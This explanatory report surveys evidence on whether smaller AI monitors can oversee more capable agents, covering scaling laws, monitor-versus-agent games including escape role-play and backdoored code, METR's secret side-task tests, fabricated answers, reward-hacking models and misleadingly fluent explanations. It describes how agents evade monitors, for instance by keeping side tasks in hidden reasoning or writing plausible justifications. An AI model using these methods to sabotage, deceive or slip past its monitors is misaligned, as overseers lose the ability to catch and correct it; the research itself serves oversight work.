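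Longer training is another way to make a small model stronger, and the Chinchilla formula shows how far it can go. When a developer splits compute in the best way, the limited number of parameters causes 46% of the reducible loss and the limited data causes the other 54%. Halving the parameters raises the first part by 26%. The smaller model can make up for this with 2.4 times as many tokens, which takes only 21% more training compute in total. A model with a fifth of the parameters needs 27 times the tokens and more than five times the compute. With a tenth of the parameters, it would need practically unlimited data to catch up. (The refitted constants put that limit at about a seventh.)

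*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a more general formula that also covers repeated data and overfitting. It predicted held-out results better than the older formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. Like them, it includes a loss from limited model size that no amount of training removes. So a small monitor may be somewhat less able than the agent even if it is trained with as much compute or more.

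Thinking time can matter as much as the choice of model. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index of nine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's small and cheap tier, scores 36 at maximum effort, about the same as Opus at low effort. This helps a developer who wants a small model to check an agent that works at low effort. But many agents work at high effort, and the gap between the two models is 22 points when both run at maximum effort.

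### Prices, lags and gaps

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that it fell 13-fold each year, faster than the five- to tenfold that Gundlach and colleagues had found earlier. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. Prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may at first charge a premium that competition then removes, in which case part of the fall is unrelated to compute.

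Buyers haven't necessarily been spending less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices per token roughly halved each year, but that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. The 13-fold figure is the better guide for a monitor that performs the same check every year, but a developer that keeps upgrading its monitor to match its agents may save nothing.

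The latest OpenAI models show how quickly a cheaper model can catch up with an expensive one. In September, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.1 Sol one point below GPT-6 Astra, the top model of its generation, at under a quarter of the cost. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a later version, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched Astra's overall score in November, when Astra was two months old, at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI publishes these models' prices but not their training compute, so the cost ratios can't be converted into compute ratios.

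Sol's two-month *lag* is the time since the best model had Sol's present score, while the *gap* is the difference in score between two models on the same day. On the day GPT-6.2 Sol caught up with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was five points ahead. A monitor has to check the agents in use today, so the gap matters more for monitoring. The lag is more useful for planning when a cheaper model could take over a check that now needs the best one.

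A steady lag can hide a growing gap if the frontier speeds up. Ho and colleagues found signs that progress on their scale went from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 in April 2024. A model one year behind would then have gone from a time horizon 3.7 times shorter than the frontier's to one 13 times shorter, without falling any further behind in months. (The acceleration fell just short of their threshold for detection, and in simulations their method often raised false alarms.)

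Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem closer to the frontier when the difference is measured in time than when it is measured in benchmark points. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. But when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. That model's weights were not yet public, and the best model that people could download was 26 points behind.

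Private questions make it harder for a developer to train on the test, deliberately or by accident, so the old index may have overstated the ability of open-weight models. The new index also contains different and harder tasks, which could account for some of the change. Zhu's price data show a similar effect from leaked tests. Leaving out tests suspected of leaking into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total of 0.73. Leaked tests can therefore distort the gaps between models, which monitoring depends on, while barely changing their order.

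The gap also varies by task. On a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change, GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model, tied with GPT-6 Astra at 42%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. GPT-6.2 Sol's overall score rose, but it lost three points on Artificial Analysis's coding index, mainly because it left more key facts out of its answers to questions about code. A monitor with that fault could detect a problem and fail to report it.

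### Reliability behind the headline score

A monitor makes thousands of judgements, most of them easy, so its rate of careless errors may matter more than the hardest problem it can solve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests for such errors with 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When all four tries had to succeed, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

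Counting the best of several tries therefore hides very large differences in reliability, while an ordinary single-try score hides much less. A model that got each answer right two-thirds of the time, with independent errors, would score 99% if one correct answer in four tries were enough, but 20% if all four had to be correct, which is close to the weakest results. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and chance alone would turn that into 85% to 92% for four in a row. They averaged 85.8%, so their small error rates explain most of their unreliability.

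A smaller monitor's extra errors compound in the same way. Suppose a monitored model answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time, and a monitor with a tenth of the compute has log-odds 0.79 lower, as on MMLU-Pro. The monitor is then right 93.6% of the time. Over four questions in a row, the monitored model gets everything right in 89% of cases and the monitor in 77%, so the gap grows from 3 points to 12. Kelly and colleagues tested both frontier models and cheaper, faster ones, but the models also differ in developer and training, so the spread in their results doesn't isolate the effect of size.

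Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A small monitor that reads commands can partly compensate for its size by thinking longer, but one that watches an agent through screenshots may not be able to.

High scores can also overstate how well a model does real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index.

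### Whether newer methods favour larger models

Most of the measured slopes come from models that learned mainly by predicting text. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while reasoning. The reinforcement learning that developers now add may widen the gap.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with small models that play chess. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted how well it did afterwards. Over the range they tested, performance R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

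R = R_ref + B · (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

R_ref is the performance at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and the slope B is how quickly performance rises as compute increases. B was steeper for models that had trained on more chess data before reinforcement learning began. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If an agent hypothetically gains six points from each tenfold increase in compute and its monitor gains five, a thousandfold increase for both gives the agent 18 points and the monitor 15, which adds three points to whatever gap they started with.

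This is a disadvantage for a monitor trained with a tenth of the compute, which would normally see about a third as many tokens. But the slope depended on the amount of training data, so a developer could reduce the disadvantage by training a small monitor for longer. Reinforcement learning also made the chess models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try, though it barely changed the larger models' chance of solving it at least once in sixteen tries. Better first tries suit a monitor, which usually gives a single verdict. However, results from chess puzzles may not carry over to frontier agents, and the straight-line trend must eventually flatten because the score has a maximum.

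Gundlach and colleagues argued from their small experiments that algorithmic progress favours large training runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this. Whitfill and colleagues provide some new evidence. They found similar slopes in their two model families, as they would expect if better algorithms help all sizes equally, but two families are too few for a strong test.

In the regressions of Mertens and colleagues, larger models appear to have gained more from shared progress. Between the first and last periods in their data, this progress added 0.80 to the log-odds of the major developers' larger models and 0.26 to those of their smaller ones. By their method of conversion, this is like multiplying the compute of the larger models by 51 and that of the smaller ones by 1.7. However, the difference in log-odds is only about one standard error, and the flatter slope for large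 models inflates their multiplier, because it takes more compute to produce the same gain. Mertens and colleagues also found weak signs of the opposite pattern, with developers of smaller models getting more from each unit of compute.

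## How detection changes with the capability gap

To find out how much of an agent's misbehaviour a monitor will miss, researchers have to measure it directly, by having many monitors watch many models and counting what gets past. A developer can't work it out from knowing that the monitor can complete tasks only a third as long as those the agent can. Far fewer researchers have measured this than have measured how compute affects ability. The two broadest attempts are a set of games by Engels and colleagues and a test by METR of agents with a secret second task. More capable monitors did better in both. How much a monitored model gained from being more capable varied a lot, and in two of the games it gained almost nothing.

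### Separate ratings for the two sides

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four games, both as the monitor, which they call the Guard, and as the monitored model, which they call Houdini.

In Mafia, a party game, one player is secretly a killer who eliminates someone every night. The five villagers, acting as the monitor, try to identify the killer by talking and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the monitor decides which is right without seeing the text the question is about. In Backdoor Code, the monitored model adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the monitor judges whether the program contains one. Wargames is a role-play set in a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates events and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

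Being good at hiding something doesn't make a model equally good at finding it, so each model has two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The team compared these with the model's general ability, approximated by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

The team expected a model's rating in a game, E, to depend on its general rating, g, in three phases:

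E = E1, if g ≤ g1

E = E1 + α·(g − g1), if g1 < g < g2

E = E2, if g ≥ g2

A model whose general ability is below g1 can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between g1 and g2, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability, with slope α. Above g2, it already plays as well as anyone can, as most adults do at noughts and crosses. All three phases appeared in a simple test game where players take turns adding one to four to a count and whoever reaches 21 wins.

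The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on where the two models are on their curves. If both monitors under consideration are above g2, the smaller one is just as good. If the smaller one is below g1, it is useless. In between, the monitor's lead over the monitored model in a particular game is

lead = h + m·g_M − k·g_A

Here g_M is the monitor's general rating, g_A is the monitored model's, m and k are the slopes for the two roles, and h is a head start that depends on the rules of the game. The usual Elo formula converts this lead into the monitor's chance of winning.

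If a developer switches to a less capable monitor, the monitor's lead over the agent falls by m points for each point of general ability given up. If the developer instead keeps the same monitor while the agent improves, the lead falls by k points for each point of general ability the agent gains. When both improve at the same pace, the lead grows if m is larger than k and shrinks if m is smaller.

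| Game | Monitor's rating as general ability rises | Monitored model's rating | Estimated success with a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the other side's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises only slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, general ability helps the monitor more than it helps the monitored model. This is encouraging for a developer that improves its monitors along with its agents, but it also means that using a weaker monitor makes oversight meaningfully less effective.

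Backdoor Code is the exception, but its steep slopes are less worrying than they look. More capable models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked as intended, and failed attempts counted as wins for the monitor. Among working flaws, those written by more capable models were no harder to detect. The slopes are therefore steep more because these models are better at the task than because they are better at hiding flaws, and the gain from being better at the task ends once nearly every attempt works. Engels and colleagues also warn that their flaws are simpler than real ones and often obvious to a person.

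The flat lines should also be interpreted cautiously. Debate gave similar results on three of its four sets of questions, but on the fourth neither side gained much from general ability. The team changed the rules of Wargames to try to make more capable models better at escaping, but this made little difference. That may be because the models all used roughly the same mix of strategies, or because describing an escape to a narrator is a poor test of the ability to carry one out.

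### What a gap of 400 points means

The success rates in the table are low. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so their figures of 9% to 14% reflect some skill. Wargames has the lowest rate despite its favourable slopes. The monitored model's rating there barely depends on its ability, so a low rate means a weak monitor does badly against almost any opponent.

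These rates are extrapolations, because the 14 models have Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. To estimate rates at a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side levels off. They also assumed that the chain of checks has the best number of steps. The rates fall further when the monitored model is stronger.

A gap of 400 Arena points is also much larger than a tenfold compute ratio usually produces. Meta trained Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, both of which are in the study, on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took roughly nine times the compute. Their ratings are 1152 and 1207, only 55 points apart. If both slopes were 1 and the game favoured neither side, a monitor 55 points behind would win 42% of the time.

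A model's age affected its rating more than its size did. Google's Gemini Pro, from December 2023, has a rating of 1131, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper-tier model released about fourteen months later, has a rating of 1356. At that pace, a monitor that is never updated would fall 400 points behind new models in about two years. Arena voters reward style as well as ability, so both conversions are rough.

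### Checking in a chain

If a monitor is too weak to check a much stronger model directly, a developer could try using models of intermediate strength. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model that checks the next one, and so on up to the strongest.

Every check has to succeed, because a single failure can put an untrustworthy model in charge of the next check. More steps make each check easier but add another chance to fail. If both slopes are 1, the general gap is D points, the monitor's head start is h points and there are n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

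P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − h)/400))]^n

If the gap is 400 points and the game favours neither side, so that h is zero, a monitor working in one step has a 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, chance of succeeding. With two steps, each monitor is only 200 points behind and has a 24% chance, but both have to succeed, so the chain's overall chance is 5.8%, which is worse than using one step.

If the game favours the monitor by 400 points, a single step has a 50% chance of success because the head start exactly cancels the gap. With two steps, each monitor is 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance, so the chance that both succeed is about 58%, and the chain does slightly better than a single step.

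| Monitor's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 21% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

For a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the head start is more than about 174 points. For a gap of 800 points, a head start of about 39 is enough. Engels and colleagues prove that as the head start grows, the best number of steps approaches a limit of D·ln(10)/400, where D is the gap. For a 400-point gap, the limit is 2.3.

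Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that a monitor already has over more capable models. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where ability helps the monitor more than the model it monitors, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best only for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, a single step works better because the later monitors in the chain would be at a disadvantage even against models of their own level.

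The formula also treats the steps as independent, which the team acknowledges may not be true of real ones. If the two steps in the second example always succeeded or failed together, the chance that both succeed would be 76% instead of 58%. But if a mistake in the first check makes the second harder, the chance could be lower.

A developer would also need to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If any failure is permanent, a 58% chance of success in one round becomes 19% over three. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring this as a half-life, the number of rounds until the chance of having avoided failure drops to one half. For a half-life of 100 rounds, the chance of failure per round must be below 0.7%. With a single step, the monitor would need a lead of about 860 points over the monitored model.

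### Agents with a second task

Games leave out much of what makes monitoring hard in practice, such as long transcripts full of harmless work. In January 2026, METR published early results from a more realistic test called SHUSHCAST. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such evidence can show which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can provide them.

An agent in this test receives a main task and a side task, and tries to complete both without a monitor detecting the side task. The monitor receives only the main task and the agent's transcript, and outputs a probability that the agent was also doing something else. The 6 main tasks ranged from looking up the number of votes in an Austrian election to a machine learning exercise that takes a person several hours. The 9 side tasks were mostly shorter, from counting the odd numbers in a list to a mathematical puzzle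 that takes about two hours. Completing the side task in secret stands in for sabotage, which would also require an agent to secretly do something its user hadn't asked for.

For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent had only a main task. METR then counted the *uncaught* runs, those in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor didn't flag the run.

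Monitors with longer time horizons caught more, and agents with longer time horizons had more uncaught runs. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the share of uncaught runs rose with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. Researchers estimate that a monitor with a tenth of the agent's training compute has a time horizon shorter by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.2, which roughly indicates where such a pair would fall on METR's trend.

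That trend is too uncertain to give an exact catch rate, though. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and come from several developers, so differences in time horizon reflect age and training methods as well as compute. METR's estimates are also less certain for some time horizons than for others. The wide range of models probably explains why METR found a clear effect of capability where Xu, with nine monitors, found no ordering, because a difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 is much easier to detect than one between two models of the same generation.

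The definition of an uncaught run also combines the ability to complete the side task with the ability to avoid detection. An agent that fails the side task counts the same as one the monitor catches, so agents can seem to get better at avoiding detection just because they complete more side tasks. The same problem affects Backdoor Code. To separate the two abilities, METR also reported results for completed side tasks alone.

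Reading the agent's reasoning helped monitors much more with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to figures that METR corrected in July 2026, monitors caught GPT-5 52% of the time on average when its reasoning was hidden and 80% when they could read it. For Claude, the catch rate rose from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out useful details, and monitors already caught Claude often without the summaries. The two agents' figures come from different sets of runs, so they don't show that GPT-5 is better at avoiding detection.

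When monitors could read the reasoning, METR had less data, and the relationship between catch rate and the time-horizon ratio was more complicated. It is therefore unclear whether readable reasoning only raises every monitor's catch rate or also makes the gap in ability matter less. The second effect would be much more valuable to a developer with a small monitor.

### How weak and strong monitors fail

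In the transcripts, monitors of different strength tend to fail in different ways. The weakest, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, sometimes didn't notice plainly suspicious actions. GPT-4o sometimes missed a side task in the middle of a long transcript.

Most monitors described what had happened better than this. A common failure was to notice an action unrelated to the main task and then decide it was probably innocent. Most of the misses by Claude Code's auto mode followed a similar pattern.

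GPT-5, the strongest monitor, caught nearly every run with a longer or more obvious side task. In most of the runs it missed, the agent could do almost all of the side task in its hidden reasoning, so very little showed in its actions. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could catch these. But GPT-5 also missed some runs that METR thinks a person would have found odd.

A larger monitor is therefore most clearly a remedy for failing to notice things.

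Some of the weak monitors' failures occurred because older models can read less text at once, and some transcripts were too long for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of its runs, and DeepSeek R1 couldn't process 8.7%. METR counted these runs as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. Splitting long transcripts into parts would fix much of this, so the weakest monitors could probably do better than the study suggests.

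### How far to trust these numbers

METR calls its study early-stage. Six main tasks and nine side tasks are too few to show which kinds of task are hard to monitor, and METR found no convincing link between a task's length and the chance of catching it. The thresholds are also noisy, because a 5% false positive rate on 120 innocent runs depends on only about six of them. When METR allowed for this, the uncertainty in the share of uncaught runs for a single pair of models was sometimes as large as 50 percentage points. Trends across many pairs are therefore more reliable than the result for any one pair.

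A 5% false positive rate is also far too high for many uses; auto mode's rate on ordinary actions was 0.4%. The study doesn't test whether a stricter threshold would reduce detection more for weaker monitors than for stronger ones.

METR also made little effort to get the best performance from either the agents or the monitors. The agents had no practice at doing two tasks at once, and few used an interesting strategy. Many acted very suspiciously, and some older models announced the side task in their output. Better prompts would probably improve the monitors too. It is hard to know which side would gain more, but the agents seem to have had more room to improve.

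In both studies, researchers prompted the models to hide something, and the models did so with whatever skill ordinary training had given them. A model that had practised hiding things might do much better. In October 2025, METR reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors in a question-answering test. A low ratio of time horizons therefore doesn't guarantee a high catch rate, especially if a developer's training rewards a model for getting past its monitor.

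### One family of models at four sizes

The models in both studies differ in many ways besides size. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of size. It used four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, as both agents and monitors, which gave 16 pairs. If all four were trained on the same amount of text, the largest took about ten times the training compute of the smallest.

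The misbehaviour in this test is inventing an answer instead of admitting failure, which agents sometimes do when they can't complete a task, for instance because a file is missing. Each monitor judged 200 deceptive and 200 honest runs from each size of agent, so guessing would score 50%.

Monitors that judged the transcripts directly, with various prompts and aids, scored 78% to 85% when the agent had 7 billion parameters and 62% to 71% when it had 72 billion. As the agent's size grew tenfold, the monitors lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this fall to the larger agents' more convincing fabrications. Smaller monitors also did notably worse than larger ones.

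The fall does not occur for every kind of problem. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.5, which is much more capable than any of the Qwen agents, judged their work without special aids on three tests.

| What the monitor looked for | 7B agent | 14B agent | 32B agent | 72B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up results | 71% | 69% | 67% | 63% |
| Broken instructions in complicated errands | 61% | 68% | 66% | 59% |
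| Unsafe actions | 62% | 60% | 53% | 57% |

Accuracy fell steadily with agent size only for made-up results, which fits the distinction between honest mistakes and deception. The differences in the other two rows are uneven enough that they may be mostly noise.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on the 7B agent's made-up results than the much smaller Qwen monitors did in the other experiment, which suggests the two sets of runs differed in difficulty. The answers counted as correct also came from a vote among three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. If an agent fooled most of the voters, a monitor that caught it would be marked wrong.

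Zhou and colleagues' method did much better on deception. A monitor answers small yes-or-no questions about the transcript, and a proof checker combines the answers. To check a travel booking, for example, the monitor extracts the arrival date and the first night at the hotel, and the proof checker applies the rule that they must match. Accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for every size of agent, and the 7B monitor scored above 90% even against the 72B agent.

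This is good evidence that dividing up the work can make a small monitor far more useful, but the method works best when someone can specify in advance which facts matter. On the complicated errands, it scored only 64% to 82%, depending on the agent, even with Claude Opus 4.5 answering the questions. A weak monitor may also be able to question an agent as it works, rather than only give a verdict. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this questioning reduced unwanted side tasks, even when the monitor scored below the agent on a general index of capability.

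### Cheating learned in training

*FormalJudge* deals with unprompted deception, but its agents had not practised getting it past a test. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Small Qwen2.5 models were given mathematics and coding problems and learned to exploit a loophole that let them earn the reward without solving the problem. Larger models then tried to detect this from the small models' chains of thought.

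As in METR's results, larger monitors generally caught more cheating, and more capable models were harder to catch. But even a monitor ten times larger than the model it was checking sometimes failed. A monitor with 72 billion parameters could catch a model with 7 billion when using the loophole took several steps of calculation, which the smaller model had to write down. The same monitor failed when using the loophole took no calculation.

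Monitoring the chain of thought hardly worked on coding problems. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct, stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was this low because the models wrote plausible justifications for answers they had reached by cheating. On mathematics it levelled off at about 0.7, mostly because the monitor could spot errors in the models' logic.

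## Whether checking stays easier than doing as models improve

Checking work often takes less ability than doing it, which is one reason to hope that a small monitor can keep up with a larger model. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer, 83 and 97. The capability gap would hardly matter if all work were like this, and some mathematics is, even at the highest level. But for most of what AI agents do, the monitor has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, and that gets harder as the agents improve.

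### A proof that a simple program can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

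*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and it only has to confirm that a rule allows each step. Whoever writes the proof has to find the argument and break it into steps small enough for the kernel to check.

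According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one checking program, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Explaining the proof is taking much longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers. Its 22 November version ran to 265 pages but still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. By then, several programs had confirmed the proof, though mathematicians could not yet follow it from beginning to end.

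A program that checks formal proofs doesn't need to improve when the models writing the proofs do. A more capable model might write a longer proof, which would take more time to check, but the rules of logic would be the same.

The program does have to be free of exploitable bugs. Breitner (2026), the creator of con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs during 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being asked. One defence is to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that the checker itself is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used both defences to certify the proof a day after its release.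 For two of the checkers, there is a mathematical proof that, assuming set theory, no false proof can get past them.

### What a formal check leaves open

A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the code, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

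Lean would reject any attempt to prove that version, so somebody would notice. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof passes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume it did.

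The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state in Lean. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. This takes one line of code on top of definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already vetted it. By contrast, one attempt to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Somebody who understands the subject has to read those lines, so a capable checker is now needed for the statement instead of the proof.

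Most work has no formal statement. When a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, no definition settles whether that includes the branches on the remote server. Even if one did, the agent's transcript would not contain a proof that each command satisfied it. *FormalJudge* got some of the benefit of formal checking by having a monitor answer small factual questions and a proof checker combine the answers, but someone had to specify which facts mattered. Without such a specification, the checker is usually another language model, which has to judge the work as a whole.

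### When the checker is another language model

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 language models check one another's work. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general-knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems, and each also served as a monitor. A monitor saw a problem and a worked solution, but not the correct answer. It reasoned in writing and then declared the solution correct or incorrect.

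Most monitors accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and the share approached 100% for solutions from the strongest models. But they caught a far smaller share of the strongest models' mistakes than of weaker models' mistakes. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison included only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise just because the models failed on different problems. The two Qwen models may also share blind spots, but nearly every monitor caught a smaller share of stronger models' mistakes in all three subjects.

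A fall this steep can cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a weak model gets 500 of 1,000 problems wrong and a strong one gets 200 wrong. At the catch rates above, the monitor would miss 160 of the weak model's mistakes and 166 of the strong model's, so a user who relied on the monitor would receive about as many uncaught mistakes from either model.

This seems to be because better models make different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently, so every later step looks right. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to count surface-level errors in the solutions and found fewer in those from better models.

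A model can become harder to check as it improves, even if it isn't trying to avoid detection. A better model avoids the obvious mistakes in a long argument, so the ones it still makes can be harder to spot. Some actions, such as running a command that wipes a database, remain easy to spot however capable the agent is.

The study also suggests that language models don't take full advantage of checking being easier. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which is like checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by factoring 8,051. On hard problems their own answers were often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions. In the hard set, the monitor's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of these false alarms. A monitor that works this way needs nearly as much ability as the model it checks.

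More capable monitors did better overall, but the benefit depended on how hard the problem was. It was steady on medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time. On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, monitor accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other two subjects, greater capability barely helped with hard problems.

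Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as monitors for filtering solutions. They kept only the solutions each monitor accepted and measured how much the share of correct ones rose. The small monitor came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model had produced the solutions. But in these cases neither monitor raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points, so matching GPT-4o there does not show that the small monitor is useful.

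A strong monitor helped most when the model it checked was fairly weak. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B, but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. A developer could therefore use a less capable agent whose mistakes the monitor can catch and lose little performance.

These models are old, and today's monitors would solve many of the problems they could not. The fall in catch rate may matter more than the rate itself, and Zhou and colleagues also found it when they tested reasoning models and an open model with 235 billion parameters. But all the problems had definite answers and all the mistakes were unintentional, so the study provides little evidence about deliberate sabotage.

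### Explanations that convince without helping

A capable model could make its work easier to check by explaining it well. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether better models' explanations help a reader, whom they call a rater, tell right answers from wrong ones.

Simply measuring the rater's accuracy would be misleading. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score for *verifiability* is the rater's average accuracy across the four groups once the explanation is available:

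v = ¼ · (wrong answers, misjudged before + wrong answers, judged correctly before + right answers, misjudged before + right answers, judged correctly before)

Each term is the share of answers in that group that the rater now judges correctly. A rater who accepts everything scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so v is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four much larger ones (Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4). The seven models answered 200 questions from each of five benchmarks in mathematics and factual knowledge, and three small commercial models acted as raters. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores on all five benchmarks, while OLMo2-7B, one of the weaker models, often had the highest. The difference came mainly from wrong answers,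 which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

Some of this may come from differences in question difficulty. A strong model makes fewer mistakes than a weak one, and probably makes them on harder questions. Grouping answers by how the rater first judged them only partly corrects for that.

Comparing training stages avoids some of this problem because it follows the same model. Over its whole training, Tulu3.1-8B became as much as 56 points more accurate on school arithmetic, but its verifiability changed little. One stage trained the model towards responses that people or other models prefer. At that stage, raters' accuracy on wrong answers they had originally accepted fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues think this training made all the model's explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed clues that those answers were wrong.

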